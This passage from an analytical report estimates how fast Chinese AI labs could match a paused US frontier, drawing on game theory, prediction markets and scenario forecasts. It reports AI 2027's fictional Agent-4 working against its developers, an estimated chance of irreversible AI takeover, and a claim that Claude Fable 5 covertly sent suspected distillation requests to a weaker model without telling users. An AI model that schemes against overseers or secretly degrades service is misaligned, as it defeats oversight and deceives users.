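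Spending seems to support this view. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest US cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But Chan also blames export controls and scarce capital, so the low figures may reflect what Chinese companies can afford more than what they want. The American Enterprise Institute has used the same $53 billion to argue the opposite. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, and the institute concluded that a US moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

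China's purchases of US chips are better evidence for Chan. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A government that wanted to reach the frontier as soon as possible would presumably let its companies buy every chip on offer, but Beijing has so far put its own chip industry first.

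China is pursuing that independence very seriously. Chan describes the chip programme as "Manhattan Project-like", and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls. Chinese leaders also talk about leading in AI. According to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Xi Jinping has made clear his ambition for global leadership. An unnamed government adviser in Beijing, cited in *Technological trade-offs*, said that the party would put its technological goals first if forced to choose, and that winning the AI race was "life or death" for it. That is only one anonymous remark, and a country can lead in AI by using it more widely than anyone else.

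Who is right may not matter much for the catch-up time. A government that wants AI in every factory would still benefit from models as good as today's best American ones, and Chinese companies are already trying to build them. Beijing's aims would matter more for a crash programme, because only the state could order rival companies to pool their chips, and it would have less reason to do so if it mainly wanted AI to be widely used.

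### What the laboratories and their investors want

DeepSeek's stated aim is much more ambitious than the government's. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company puts AGI ahead of profit and will probably keep its best models open (Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026)). He named compute as the main constraint and blamed the gap with the leaders on access to resources, not technical ability, according to the Chinese financial news report *DeepSeek估值520亿美元创始人优先发展AGI* (中财网, 2026). He also plans large computing clusters. If he thinks DeepSeek is behind mainly because it lacks compute, he has little reason to give up when the leader stops.

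*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a more personal account, a September blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu. Liu expects AI to match his own programming skill within a year and doesn't welcome it. He keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the same models without him, leaving him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI, and hopes that DeepSeek's open models will stop a few companies from controlling the most advanced AI.

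A US halt would only partly remove Liu's first reason, because DeepSeek would still have to compete with Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. It might strengthen the second, because if the best American models stopped improving, a Chinese laboratory could give everyone an equally good one within a year or so.

Moonshot and Zhipu also seem to want more than cheap copies of American models, judging by what their heads said about new methods at the Beijing conference in January. But they have strong commercial motives too. Within 48 hours of Kimi K3's release, demand nearly exceeded Moonshot's server capacity, and the company suspended new consumer subscriptions (钛媒体's *Anthropic的中国门徒*, "Anthropic's Chinese disciples"). The article describes Anthropic's success as a partly proven path for Chinese model companies. A company following that path needs better models to sell, whether or not it believes in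 AGI.

Investors are the least dependable of the three groups. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's breakthrough sped up AI adoption in China but raised questions about whether China's AI strategy was economically viable. DeepSeek's first outside funding round valued it at about $52 billion. Its founder, Liang, led the round, which strengthened his control (Jiang 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). But in July, DeepSeek suspended a second round after his leaked remarks about its reliance on Nvidia and China's AI gap spread online (Stanciuc 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*).

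A halt could make investors more or less willing to fund Chinese laboratories. Chinese models would become more valuable if customers could no longer expect a better American one every few months. But if the halt forced US companies to use all their chips to serve customers, the price of American models might fall sharply, and Chinese laboratories would lose revenue they need for research.

### How China responded to the American debate

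Chinese officials and state media mostly treated the American proposals to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. They had some reason to, because Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China and crack down on smuggling.

Two days after the essay appeared, a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for cooperation. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry described the essay as further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony". In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had similarly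 criticised the company for advising Washington to slow China's AI development instead of calling for dialogue.

Some Chinese commentators doubted that any slowdown would happen. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, told the Global Times that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wanted the others to slow down while it kept running (Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026)). Anyone who took that view would need convincing evidence that a halt was real before changing course in response.

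Beijing did not rule out talks. Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for discussing AI with the United States, which many observers took as the government's position. The conditions were that the two countries distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and that Washington first prove that any rules also bind its own companies. A verified halt by US laboratories would do much to meet the second condition, but export controls would still be an obstacle to meeting the first. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute.

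The autumn talks between the US and China produced no commitment to slow AI development, though in November Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)).

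Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. So by the end of November, the two countries had ways to warn each other of an accident but no arrangement that would give China a reason to stop if the United States did.

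Bessent had said in September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". China's response is consistent with that prediction but does not test it, because no US laboratory had halted and Beijing was responding to a proposal that combined a slowdown with an effort to widen the American lead.

### When a laggard should stop

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when a country that is behind would do better to pause. Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it as safe as possible. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a cost $C$.

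In the model, racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% risk of losing control. A state that pauses can still win later without that risk, so its pause is temporary.

Take a leader that is well ahead, by 0.3 on the paper's capability scale, and suppose that technological uncertainty is low (0.1) and the winner takes everything ($W=1$). If both states pause, the laggard has a 4.7% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.047. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises to 18.2%, and its expected payoff is

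$$0.182\times(0.85-0.15C)$$

If losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, $C$ is 2. Racing is then worth 0.10 to the laggard, about twice as much as pausing, so the laggard races. The leader does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion", because the laggard uses the leader's caution to overtake it.

The laggard stops only if $C$ is above a threshold. The table shows how that threshold changes as we vary the example's assumptions one at a time.

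| Case | The laggard does better by stopping if $C$ is above |
|---|---|
| The leader pauses (the example) | 3.9 |
| The winner's advantage is smaller ($W=0.7$) | 2.5 |
| Technological uncertainty is higher (0.2) | 1.9 |
| The two sides are level | 1.6 |
| The leader races | 17.8 |

The last row gives the best theoretical argument against Bessent's view. While the leader races, the laggard faces most of the danger whatever it does, so it gains little by stopping. Once the leader pauses, the remaining danger comes from the laggard's own race. The pause therefore lowers the threshold from 17.8 to 3.9, and a laggard that puts $C$ between the two would race against an active leader but stop if the leader paused.

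It is unclear where Beijing would put $C$. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks from AI more concretely and had launched its own counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Chinese technology media have received Western writing on AI safety surprisingly well, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Xi has called for AI to remain "always under human control".

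But the Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably fears a rushed American AI system more than anything its own labs might build. If so, a US halt would remove the danger that worries Beijing most. In the model, both sides face the same 15% risk, but a government that thought its own risk was much lower would have less reason to stop.

The model also concerns superintelligence, while a follower catching up with a paused frontier would be building something that already exists. American companies would have run models of that strength for months, so fear of losing control would do little to stop a follower from matching them. That fear might do more to stop it from overtaking them. With $C$ at 2, the laggard in the example races when it is far behind but would rather pause when the two sides are level, because it then has an even chance of winning without the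 gamble. Roussel and colleagues model a single decision, so their example only suggests that a follower would race to catch up and then pause.

### Three responses to a halt

A follower could respond to a halt by keeping its present pace, speeding up or slowing down. The earlier example of a follower with an eighth of the leader's compute shows roughly how much each choice would change the forecast.

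| Response | What happens to the follower's compute | Catch-up time if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present pace | Grows 2.5-fold a year | 12 months | 19 months |
| Speed up | Doubles at once, then grows 4-fold a year | 7 months | 9 months |
| Ease off | Grows 1.5-fold a year | 17 months | 31 months |
| Stop adding compute | Stays the same | 23 months | 62 months |

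Chinese companies seem most likely to keep their present pace in the first months. They have already ordered chips and planned their next models, they compete with one another as well as with American laboratories, and many people in China would doubt that the halt was real.

A follower would have more reason to speed up once it believed the halt was real. A company that is always half a year behind might struggle to persuade investors to pay for one huge training run, but it would have an easier time if that run could produce the best model in the world. Its government might also see a rare chance to take the lead. Pooling chips or turning away customers could immediately double a follower's research compute, but fourfold growth after that would probably require large imports of Nvidia chips.

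A follower might ease off during a pause because it may be developing better models mainly to keep up with the leader. Without new American models to compete with, a lab could spend more of its compute on products, which would suit a government that wants AI adopted widely. Whatever its motives, the follower would also have less to copy from the leader, which makes the slower efficiency growth in the last column more likely. A follower that eased off and had much less to copy would need about two and a half years in this example, instead of one.

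Gan's simple formula gives a narrower range. Doubling the speed of the baseline follower's own research would cut its catch-up time from 12 months to about 8, and halving that speed would raise it to about 16. Motives matter less in this formula because copying supplies most of the follower's early progress.

The forecast would lengthen that much only if every strong follower eased off, because the catch-up time depends on whichever one arrives first. Even if Alibaba and the other large companies lost interest, a single lab that started with a thirtieth of the leader's compute and increased it 2.5-fold a year would match the paused frontier in 20 to 31 months. DeepSeek could plausibly be that lab if it could keep raising money, because Liang controls it and says he is indifferent to short-term profit.

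## What prediction markets and forecasting questions say

Traders on prediction markets can bet on whether a Chinese company will have the world's best AI model. In May and June 2026, they put the chance of this happening by the end of the year at 8 to 12%. These bets are about passing American laboratories that keep advancing, so the low odds are compatible with a follower matching a paused frontier within months.

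On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 12%. Manifold works similarly but uses play money. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them into a community forecast.

### Betting on first place

Most of the markets depend on Arena, the site where visitors vote between anonymous answers. Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* lists Kalshi's question for 2026, which pays out if a Chinese model is alone in first place before the year ends. Polymarket Explorer's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* gives Polymarket's rule, which instead compares scores at the time of the market's check.

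Earlier versions traded even lower. Robinhood's *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?* listed the 2025 contract at 3 cents two weeks before its deadline. Orrery showed a Polymarket contract for June 2026 at 2 cents six weeks before it expired.

| Market | What counts as yes | Deadline | Price for yes | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 2025 | A Chinese model has the highest Arena score; a tie is enough | Dec. 31, 2025 | not shown | 893 traders, $338,000 |
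| Robinhood, 2025 | A Chinese model is alone at the top rank, without style control | Before 2026 | 3% (Dec. 17, 2025) | not shown |
| Polymarket, June 2026 | Highest Arena score; a tie is enough | June 30, 2026 | 2% (May 18, 2026) | $250,000 |
| Polymarket, December 2026 | Strictly the highest Arena score | Dec. 31, 2026 | 8% (May 20, 2026) | not shown |
| Kalshi, 2026 | Alone at the top rank, without style control | Before 2027 | 12% (June 8, 2026) | not shown |

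All these prices predate Kimi K3, which came out on July 16. A later market covers only programming. It will pay out on whichever company leads the coding average on the LiveBench benchmark on December 31, 2026. On August 27 Anthropic's contract traded near 60 cents and there were no bids on the contracts for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). K3 was in ninth place, 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.

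The same article reports forecasts from a panel of eight people it describes as experts, who disagreed a good deal with the traders about which American company would win. Their median for Anthropic was only 35%, slightly below the 36.7% for OpenAI. They gave 9.5% to companies without a contract on Kalshi.

### The State of AI Report's forecast

In October 2025, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would top a global leaderboard within a year (Air Street Press, *The State of AI 2025*, 2025). The report's wording was that a Chinese laboratory "overtakes the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard", such as Arena (then called LMArena) or Artificial Analysis.

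A year later, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counted the forecast as correct because K3 had reached first place on Arena's web-development board in July, while acknowledging that this was a lead on one task and not "overall or sustained model supremacy". State of AI Report's earlier *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had set a stricter standard, requiring broad capability and a lead that survived routine updates: "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." By that standard the forecast failed. The main report, *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), describes the frontier as a race between three American laboratories.

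Mowshowitz had opened a Manifold market on the forecast, to be resolved by the report's grade. His *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* gives the market's early price as 34%. His own estimate was 40%, down from 55% before he saw the price. He thought it very unlikely that a Chinese lab would really have the best model in 2026, but considered Arena "rather hackable". GPT-5 Pro's estimate was 74% and Claude Sonnet's was 60%.

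Whether the traders or GPT-5 Pro forecast better depends on how the outcome is judged. A common measure of accuracy is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the event counts as having happened, the traders' 34% scores 0.44 and GPT-5 Pro's 74% scores 0.07. Under the stricter standard, it doesn't count, so the traders score 0.12 and GPT-5 Pro scores 0.55.

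### Passing a moving frontier and reaching a stopped one

Suppose a follower is 8 points behind on the ECI and gaining 14 points a year. If the leader also gains 14 points a year, the follower never catches up, and a contract on it taking first place should be nearly worthless. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 8/14 of a year, or about seven months.

More generally, let $G$ be the gap, $f$ the follower's speed and $\nu$ the leader's. The follower draws level after

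$$T=\frac{G}{f-\nu}$$

and a halt sets $\nu$ to zero. The table shows how far apart the two answers are for an 8-point gap.

| Follower's speed (points a year) | Months to draw level if the leader gains 14 points a year | Months if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | never | 6.9 |
| 16 | 48 | 6.0 |
| 18 | 24 | 5.3 |
| 22 | 12 | 4.4 |

The follower would have to progress more than one and a half times as fast as the leader to catch up within a year if the leader kept advancing. If the leader paused, speeding up from 14 points a year to 22 would let the follower catch up only two and a half months sooner.

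Real prices are above zero because progress is irregular, and a follower may release an unusually good model when the leader's progress is unusually slow. If the 8-point gap has no trend but fluctuates randomly, with a standard deviation of 5 points over the life of the market, the follower has a 5.5% chance of being ahead on the last day. Its chance of being ahead at any point up to then is twice that, 11%, because a follower that takes the lead early is as likely to be behind on the last day as ahead. These figures are close to the 8% on Polymarket, which checks only once, and the 12% on Kalshi, where a lead on any day before the deadline is enough.

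That agreement shows only that a price of around 10% is compatible with a seven-month catch-up time. A 16-point gap that fluctuated by 10 points would give the same two probabilities, but the follower would need about 14 months to catch up after a halt. The price depends on the size of the gap relative to its fluctuations, while the catch-up time depends on the size of the gap and the follower's own speed.

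The seven-month estimate also depends on the follower keeping its pace after the leader stops. If half of the follower's progress came from diffusion, and that diffusion shrank in proportion to the gap as it narrowed, catching up would take nine and a half months.

scaling01 distinguishes the lag, or backward-looking gap, from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will take to reach today's best model. The forward-looking gap is much nearer to a catch-up time, but it is probably shorter, because without a halt the follower can also learn from the leader's newer models.

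### Questions with a fixed target

A few forecasters have bet on when a Chinese model would reach a score that an American model had already achieved.

OpenAI announced results for its o3 model on December 20, 2024. A Manifold market, *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance*, would resolve yes if a Chinese developer announced a model that equaled any one of six of those results by February 2025. The six included 96.7% on AIME and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, and the developer's own announcement was sufficient evidence. On January 31, the market had 21 traders and a probability of 2%. DeepSeek's R1, released eleven days earlier, scored well below o3 on both benchmarks.

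*Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* gave Chinese models a full year to beat o3's 25.2% on FrontierMath. On December 14, 2025, with 108 traders and two and a half weeks left, the price was 15%. By then, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was within a point of o3 on the ECI. FrontierMath is harder for Chinese models than most tests are, but the rule also required Epoch AI to verify the score, and in January some traders had doubted that it would. The price therefore partly reflected whether traders expected Epoch to run the test.

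In October 2024 the State of AI Report also made a fixed-target forecast, predicting that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks within a year. R1 did so in about three months, although it led by less than one percentage point on each of the three benchmarks the report used to grade the forecast. Mowshowitz thought this was an easy call. On the ECI, however, no Chinese model scored as high as o1 until seven months after o1's release.

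These questions come closest to measuring a catch-up time, but their deadlines and targets differ too much for anyone to combine the forecasts into one estimate. A more useful set of questions would use a single target, such as the ECI of the best US model on a given day, and ask how likely a Chinese model is to reach it within 6, 12, 18 and 24 months.

### How the rules and the trading distort prices

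Visitors to Arena tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers, so the site offers "style control", a statistical adjustment for such features. Kalshi's rules require traders to remove this adjustment, so presentation counts for more. A Chinese company could therefore win the bet by making its model's answers more pleasant to read, even if a competitor had a better model.

Arena also has several boards, and the markets in the table use the main one. After K3's launch, Fortune (2026) reported that an Arena benchmark had ranked K3 ahead of Anthropic's models as the best available. K3 ranked first on the web-development board.

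Stanford HAI has published conflicting accounts of the main leaderboard's history. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes US and Chinese models as having traded the top place since early 2025, but a chart description on the report's summary page, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), has US models leading throughout.

Ties matter because the leaders are close. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored between 1,503 and 1,481 on Arena, while Alibaba's best scored 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. A Chinese model had to pass all four American companies to lead, so a bad release by one of them would have helped it little. If it had tied for first place, holders of the June contract would have won, while holders of the December contract would have lost. Polymarket Explorer's *Best Chinese AI Company end of May?* breaks any remaining tie alphabetically, which would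 put Meituan ahead of Xiaomi.

The company that owns a winning model may not have done most of the work of building it. In August the American company Abacus.AI ranked fifth on LiveBench's coding average, four places above K3, with a model it had fine-tuned from K3. Abacus.AI had no contract on Kalshi, and all nine contracts would pay nothing if an unlisted company finished first.

Thin trading makes small differences in price meaningless. Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* had $250,000 of trading in total but only $72 in the previous day. Orrery found no recent trades behind the 2-cent price. The 2025 market was more active, with 4,464 transactions by 893 traders according to Polymarket Explorer, but that is still few traders, and anyone with a few thousand dollars could probably move a quiet market by several cents. The missing bids for DeepSeek and Alibaba on Kalshi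 are even weaker evidence, because they show that nobody wanted to buy at that moment and don't give a probability.

### If the question were conditional on a pause

None of these questions is conditional on a US pause. Metaculus has listed a question on whether three or more frontier laboratories would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities, but it is only about whether something like a pause happens, not what a Chinese follower would do next.

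Traders in a conditional market could bet on whether a Chinese laboratory would match the paused frontier within a year of a US halt, and get their money back if no halt took place. But few people want to tie up money in a bet that will probably be void.

A bigger difficulty is that the condition carries information. Suppose the American lead is equally likely to be comfortable or thin. With a comfortable lead, a Chinese laboratory has a 10% chance of catching up within a year of a halt, and with a thin one 90%. If the government ordered a halt regardless of the lead, the chance would be 50%. But suppose it would order one in 30% of the cases where the lead is comfortable and only 5% of those where it is thin. A halt is then a sign that the lead is comfortable, with a probability of 30/35, or 86%. The correct price for the conditional contract is

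$$0.86\times 0.10+0.14\times 0.90\approx 0.21$$

A reader who took 21% as the risk of halting would underestimate it by more than half.

The bias can also go the other way. A pause would probably follow an alarming event, and some such events would help the follower directly. One of the State of AI Report's open forecasts for 2027 is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model. If a Chinese group stole them and Washington responded with a halt, the follower might catch up immediately. Traders would have to price in that case, even though it is irrelevant to a calm, planned pause.

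Questions about when the follower will reach a fixed target avoid the problem because they don't require the leader to pause. A smaller problem is that the leader keeps advancing, and the follower keeps learning from it until the follower reaches the target.

### How accurate forecasters have been

Metaculus users were right about China in three resolved questions, but the questions set a low bar. In one, 136 forecasters gave an 83% chance that China would have a frontier AI laboratory before 2026 (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), and it resolved yes on May 28, 2024. In another, *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?*, 37 forecasters gave an 81% chance, and it also resolved yes.

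The third question, Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), set a threshold of $2.1\times10^{24}$ computing operations, about a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The median forecast of 14 users was July 3, 2024, and the middle half of the distribution ran from late February to early November. The question resolved on May 28, five weeks before the median and on the same day as the question about a frontier laboratory. The matching dates suggest that both questions used a tenth of GPT-4's compute as the threshold for "frontier". That would explain how China could have a frontier laboratory in 2024 even though every record on the ECI has been American.

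The State of AI Report has a longer record, with 69 graded forecasts since 2018. Of these, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The forecasts don't include probabilities, so the 48% hit rate could reflect poor judgment or a preference for bold predictions. GPT-5 Pro had estimated that 3.1 of the ten forecasts from 2025 would come true. Two did, and five more were partly right.

AI benchmark designers have often underestimated progress. Benaich reports that within months, models are approaching the maximum scores on mathematics, scientific reasoning and coding benchmarks that were meant to challenge them for years.

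If forecasters underestimate progress equally in both countries, the errors cancel in a bet on who will be in first place, but not in a forecast of how soon a follower would reach a fixed level. Suppose that, in the example with an 8-point gap, both sides gained 28 points a year instead of 14. The follower would still never pass a moving leader, but if the leader stopped and the follower kept that pace, the follower would draw level in three and a half months instead of seven.

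## What scenario models and experts forecast

The AI Futures Project made the most direct forecast, estimating in August 2026 that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted US frontier. Other forecasters have answered related questions, such as how far behind China will be in 2028 or when a Chinese developer will match one particular model. Their answers range from a few months to two years, partly because the questions differ.

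### The one-year estimate

The forecast is one sentence in a long post on how to slow US AI development. The project starts from a lead of four to eight months and lengthens it because much of China's progress comes from distilling US models and using US algorithms. It gives no range around the year.

The project used the estimate to answer the objection that slowing down at home would let China win. It hoped that China might slow down too, or that a deal might become possible later. If neither happened, the United States could use up part of its lead and then speed up again before China overtook it. The project therefore thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone. An international agreement might gain years or even decades.

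Only the first of the post's four proposals is a full halt, and the project sees it as a stopgap. The other three would slow research without stopping it, so a follower would have to catch up with a frontier that was still advancing.

The second proposal would require laboratories to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for capability research, and the project assumes that the safety work would add as much progress as another 5% spent on capability research. If laboratories would otherwise spend half their compute on capability research, then under Gan's square-root rule they would still progress at about 45% of full speed. A follower with 18% of the leader's compute could not progress that fast through its own research, so the United States would probably keep a smaller lead.

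Under the third, laboratories could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. With China four to eight months behind, Chinese developers might then have better research tools than American ones, because they could use their newest models immediately, though they would still have fewer chips.

The fourth would cap the risk that each company could run, as estimated by outside assessors. In the post's example, going at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A cap of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies would cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. But at 1% a month the combined risk reaches 40% after 17 months, which is no longer than development takes at full speed, so the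 example doesn't show how the project would use a year of lead. If the companies took an extra year, the cap would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total risk at about 40%.

The estimate is also for a halt in 2026. The AI Futures Project's members were confident that the United States should slow down sharply once AI could automate coding, but they disagreed about whether to do so immediately. In the comments under the project's post, one reader argued that a binding US rule would take four to six years, and another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. If a halt came years later, both the lag and China's dependence on American work could be very different.

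### The pause in *AI 2027*

Members of the same project had already imagined a pause in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. They intended it as a prediction, not a recommendation, and thought that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

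In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind. Those two months represent at least twice as much research as the earlier six did. AI has sped up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress tenfold by June and 25-fold by August, so two months are worth between 20 and 50 months of research without AI. In early 2026 AI made progress only 1.5 times as fast, so six months at that speed were worth nine.

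*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. OpenBrain races on in one, and in the other a committee votes to slow down after researchers find signs that the company's latest model, Agent-4, is working against them. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a model whose reasoning people can follow. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up by December.

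DeepCent thus needs about two or three months to make up a two-month lag. In the project's 2026 estimate, catching up takes one and a half to three times as long as the lag. One reason for the difference is that OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model, so DeepCent has a smaller gap to close. DeepCent also depends much less on OpenBrain by then. It has lost its last spy and automated much of its own research, so OpenBrain's slowdown barely slows it. If the halt came in 2026, Chinese developers would still rely more on American work.

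In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain regains its lead over China's DeepCent by getting more compute. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry, to move most of the compute of five other US companies to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028, after two months, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. OpenBrain's speedup is only a third larger, despite its extra compute and cyberattacks that slow DeepCent by 25 to 40%. A leader that planned to stop and restart could not count on pulling away quickly.

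### Leads that depend on chip controls

*Why America Wins*, a companion essay by the AI Futures Project, forecasts that China will stay three to six months behind through 2028 even though it steals algorithms and finished models. This range fits the scenario only loosely, since DeepCent is two months behind in August 2027 and has caught up by December in the slowdown ending.

The project expects America to keep its advantage in compute, but it also expects ideas to leak. It thinks these leaks are why all the big companies are within about a year of each other. After a halt there would soon be little left to leak, so catching up would take longer than three to six months.

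Beyond 2028, the forecast depends on how well the United States enforces its chip controls. With weak enforcement, the project expects a slight US lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030, and significant Chinese chip production in the early 2030s. With strict enforcement, it expects the lead to stay strong until 2035 or later. If the United States paused in 2030, China could therefore need several years or almost no time to catch up, depending on how strictly the United States had enforced the controls.

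Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, also starts from America's advantage in chips but arrives at a much longer lead. In its first scenario, the United States tightens chip controls, stops most smuggling and remote use of foreign data centres, and disrupts distillation. US models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China has nothing like that year's best new American models until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario Washington does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. (Anthropic's summary goes further and warns that China might even overtake the United States, but the scenario itself still has Chinese models slightly behind.)

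The company argues that an advantage in chips compounds, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and better models then do more of the research. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's halves to 2% in 2027.

In both scenarios the leader keeps advancing, but they can also be used to estimate how long China would take to catch up if the United States halted. If China goes from six months behind in mid-2026 to 12 months behind in mid-2028, it will have covered 18 months of American progress in 24 months, which is three quarters of the American pace. If the United States then halted, China would need 16 months to catch up at that speed. If China is instead 24 months behind in mid-2028, it will have covered only six months of American progress, a quarter of the American pace, and would need eight years to catch up.

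The top of Anthropic's range therefore requires Chinese progress to become much slower than American progress almost immediately. American and Chinese scores had been rising at similar rates until the summer of 2026. Such a large difference in speed is more plausible if automated research speeds up American laboratories but not Chinese ones.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed seven of the Anthropic paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He noted that in January 2025 Amodei had predicted transformative AI by 2026 or 2027, while the new paper put it in 2028. Anthropic expected armies to use new AI capabilities within weeks, but Ding's research found that electricity took decades to change armies. He doubted that China would make better use of equally good models, since its businesses adopt cloud computing at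 half the American rate. He also rejected the choice between a future built on American technology and one built on Chinese technology, since Perplexity, a US company, already offered its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Most of these objections concern the value of a lead. Ding gave no estimate of how long a lead would last, but he warned that export controls could speed up China's development of high-end chips, which would matter more the longer the competition went on. His argument about timing, which compared transformative AI to a basketball prospect who is always two years away, has held up poorly. By November, the AI Futures Project expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

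Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because it competes with cheap Chinese models. It asked for tighter limits on Chinese developers' chips, action against distillation, and government help in selling American AI abroad. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first sent requests to a weaker model, without telling the user, if they looked like distillation. AI researchers accused the company of trying to hamper open-source research, and it apologised.

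The forecast could still be right despite this interest, and the earlier calculation for an 11-to-one compute advantage gave a similar range of 14 to 22 months. But the forecast of 12 to 24 months assumes that the policies Anthropic wants would work as intended, and the company has an incentive to be optimistic about that.

### A deal in place of a lead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China slow down together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, and restart five years later. Each country declares its chips and lets inspectors into its data centres.

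Both countries would also publish all their AI research, which would give away any American lead in methods. The project accepts this as part of a deal because it makes cheating easier to detect, but is less keen on the United States doing so alone.

A lead would still matter in one way, because each country needs enough time to respond if the other cheats. That time shrinks as chips pile up during the pause. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much, both well short of five years. The project also warns that unused compute could make progress very fast if the agreement collapsed, and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a deterrent.

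### Forecasts for matching Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7, 2026. Forecasts of when China would match it are closer to estimates of catch-up time, because the target is fixed.

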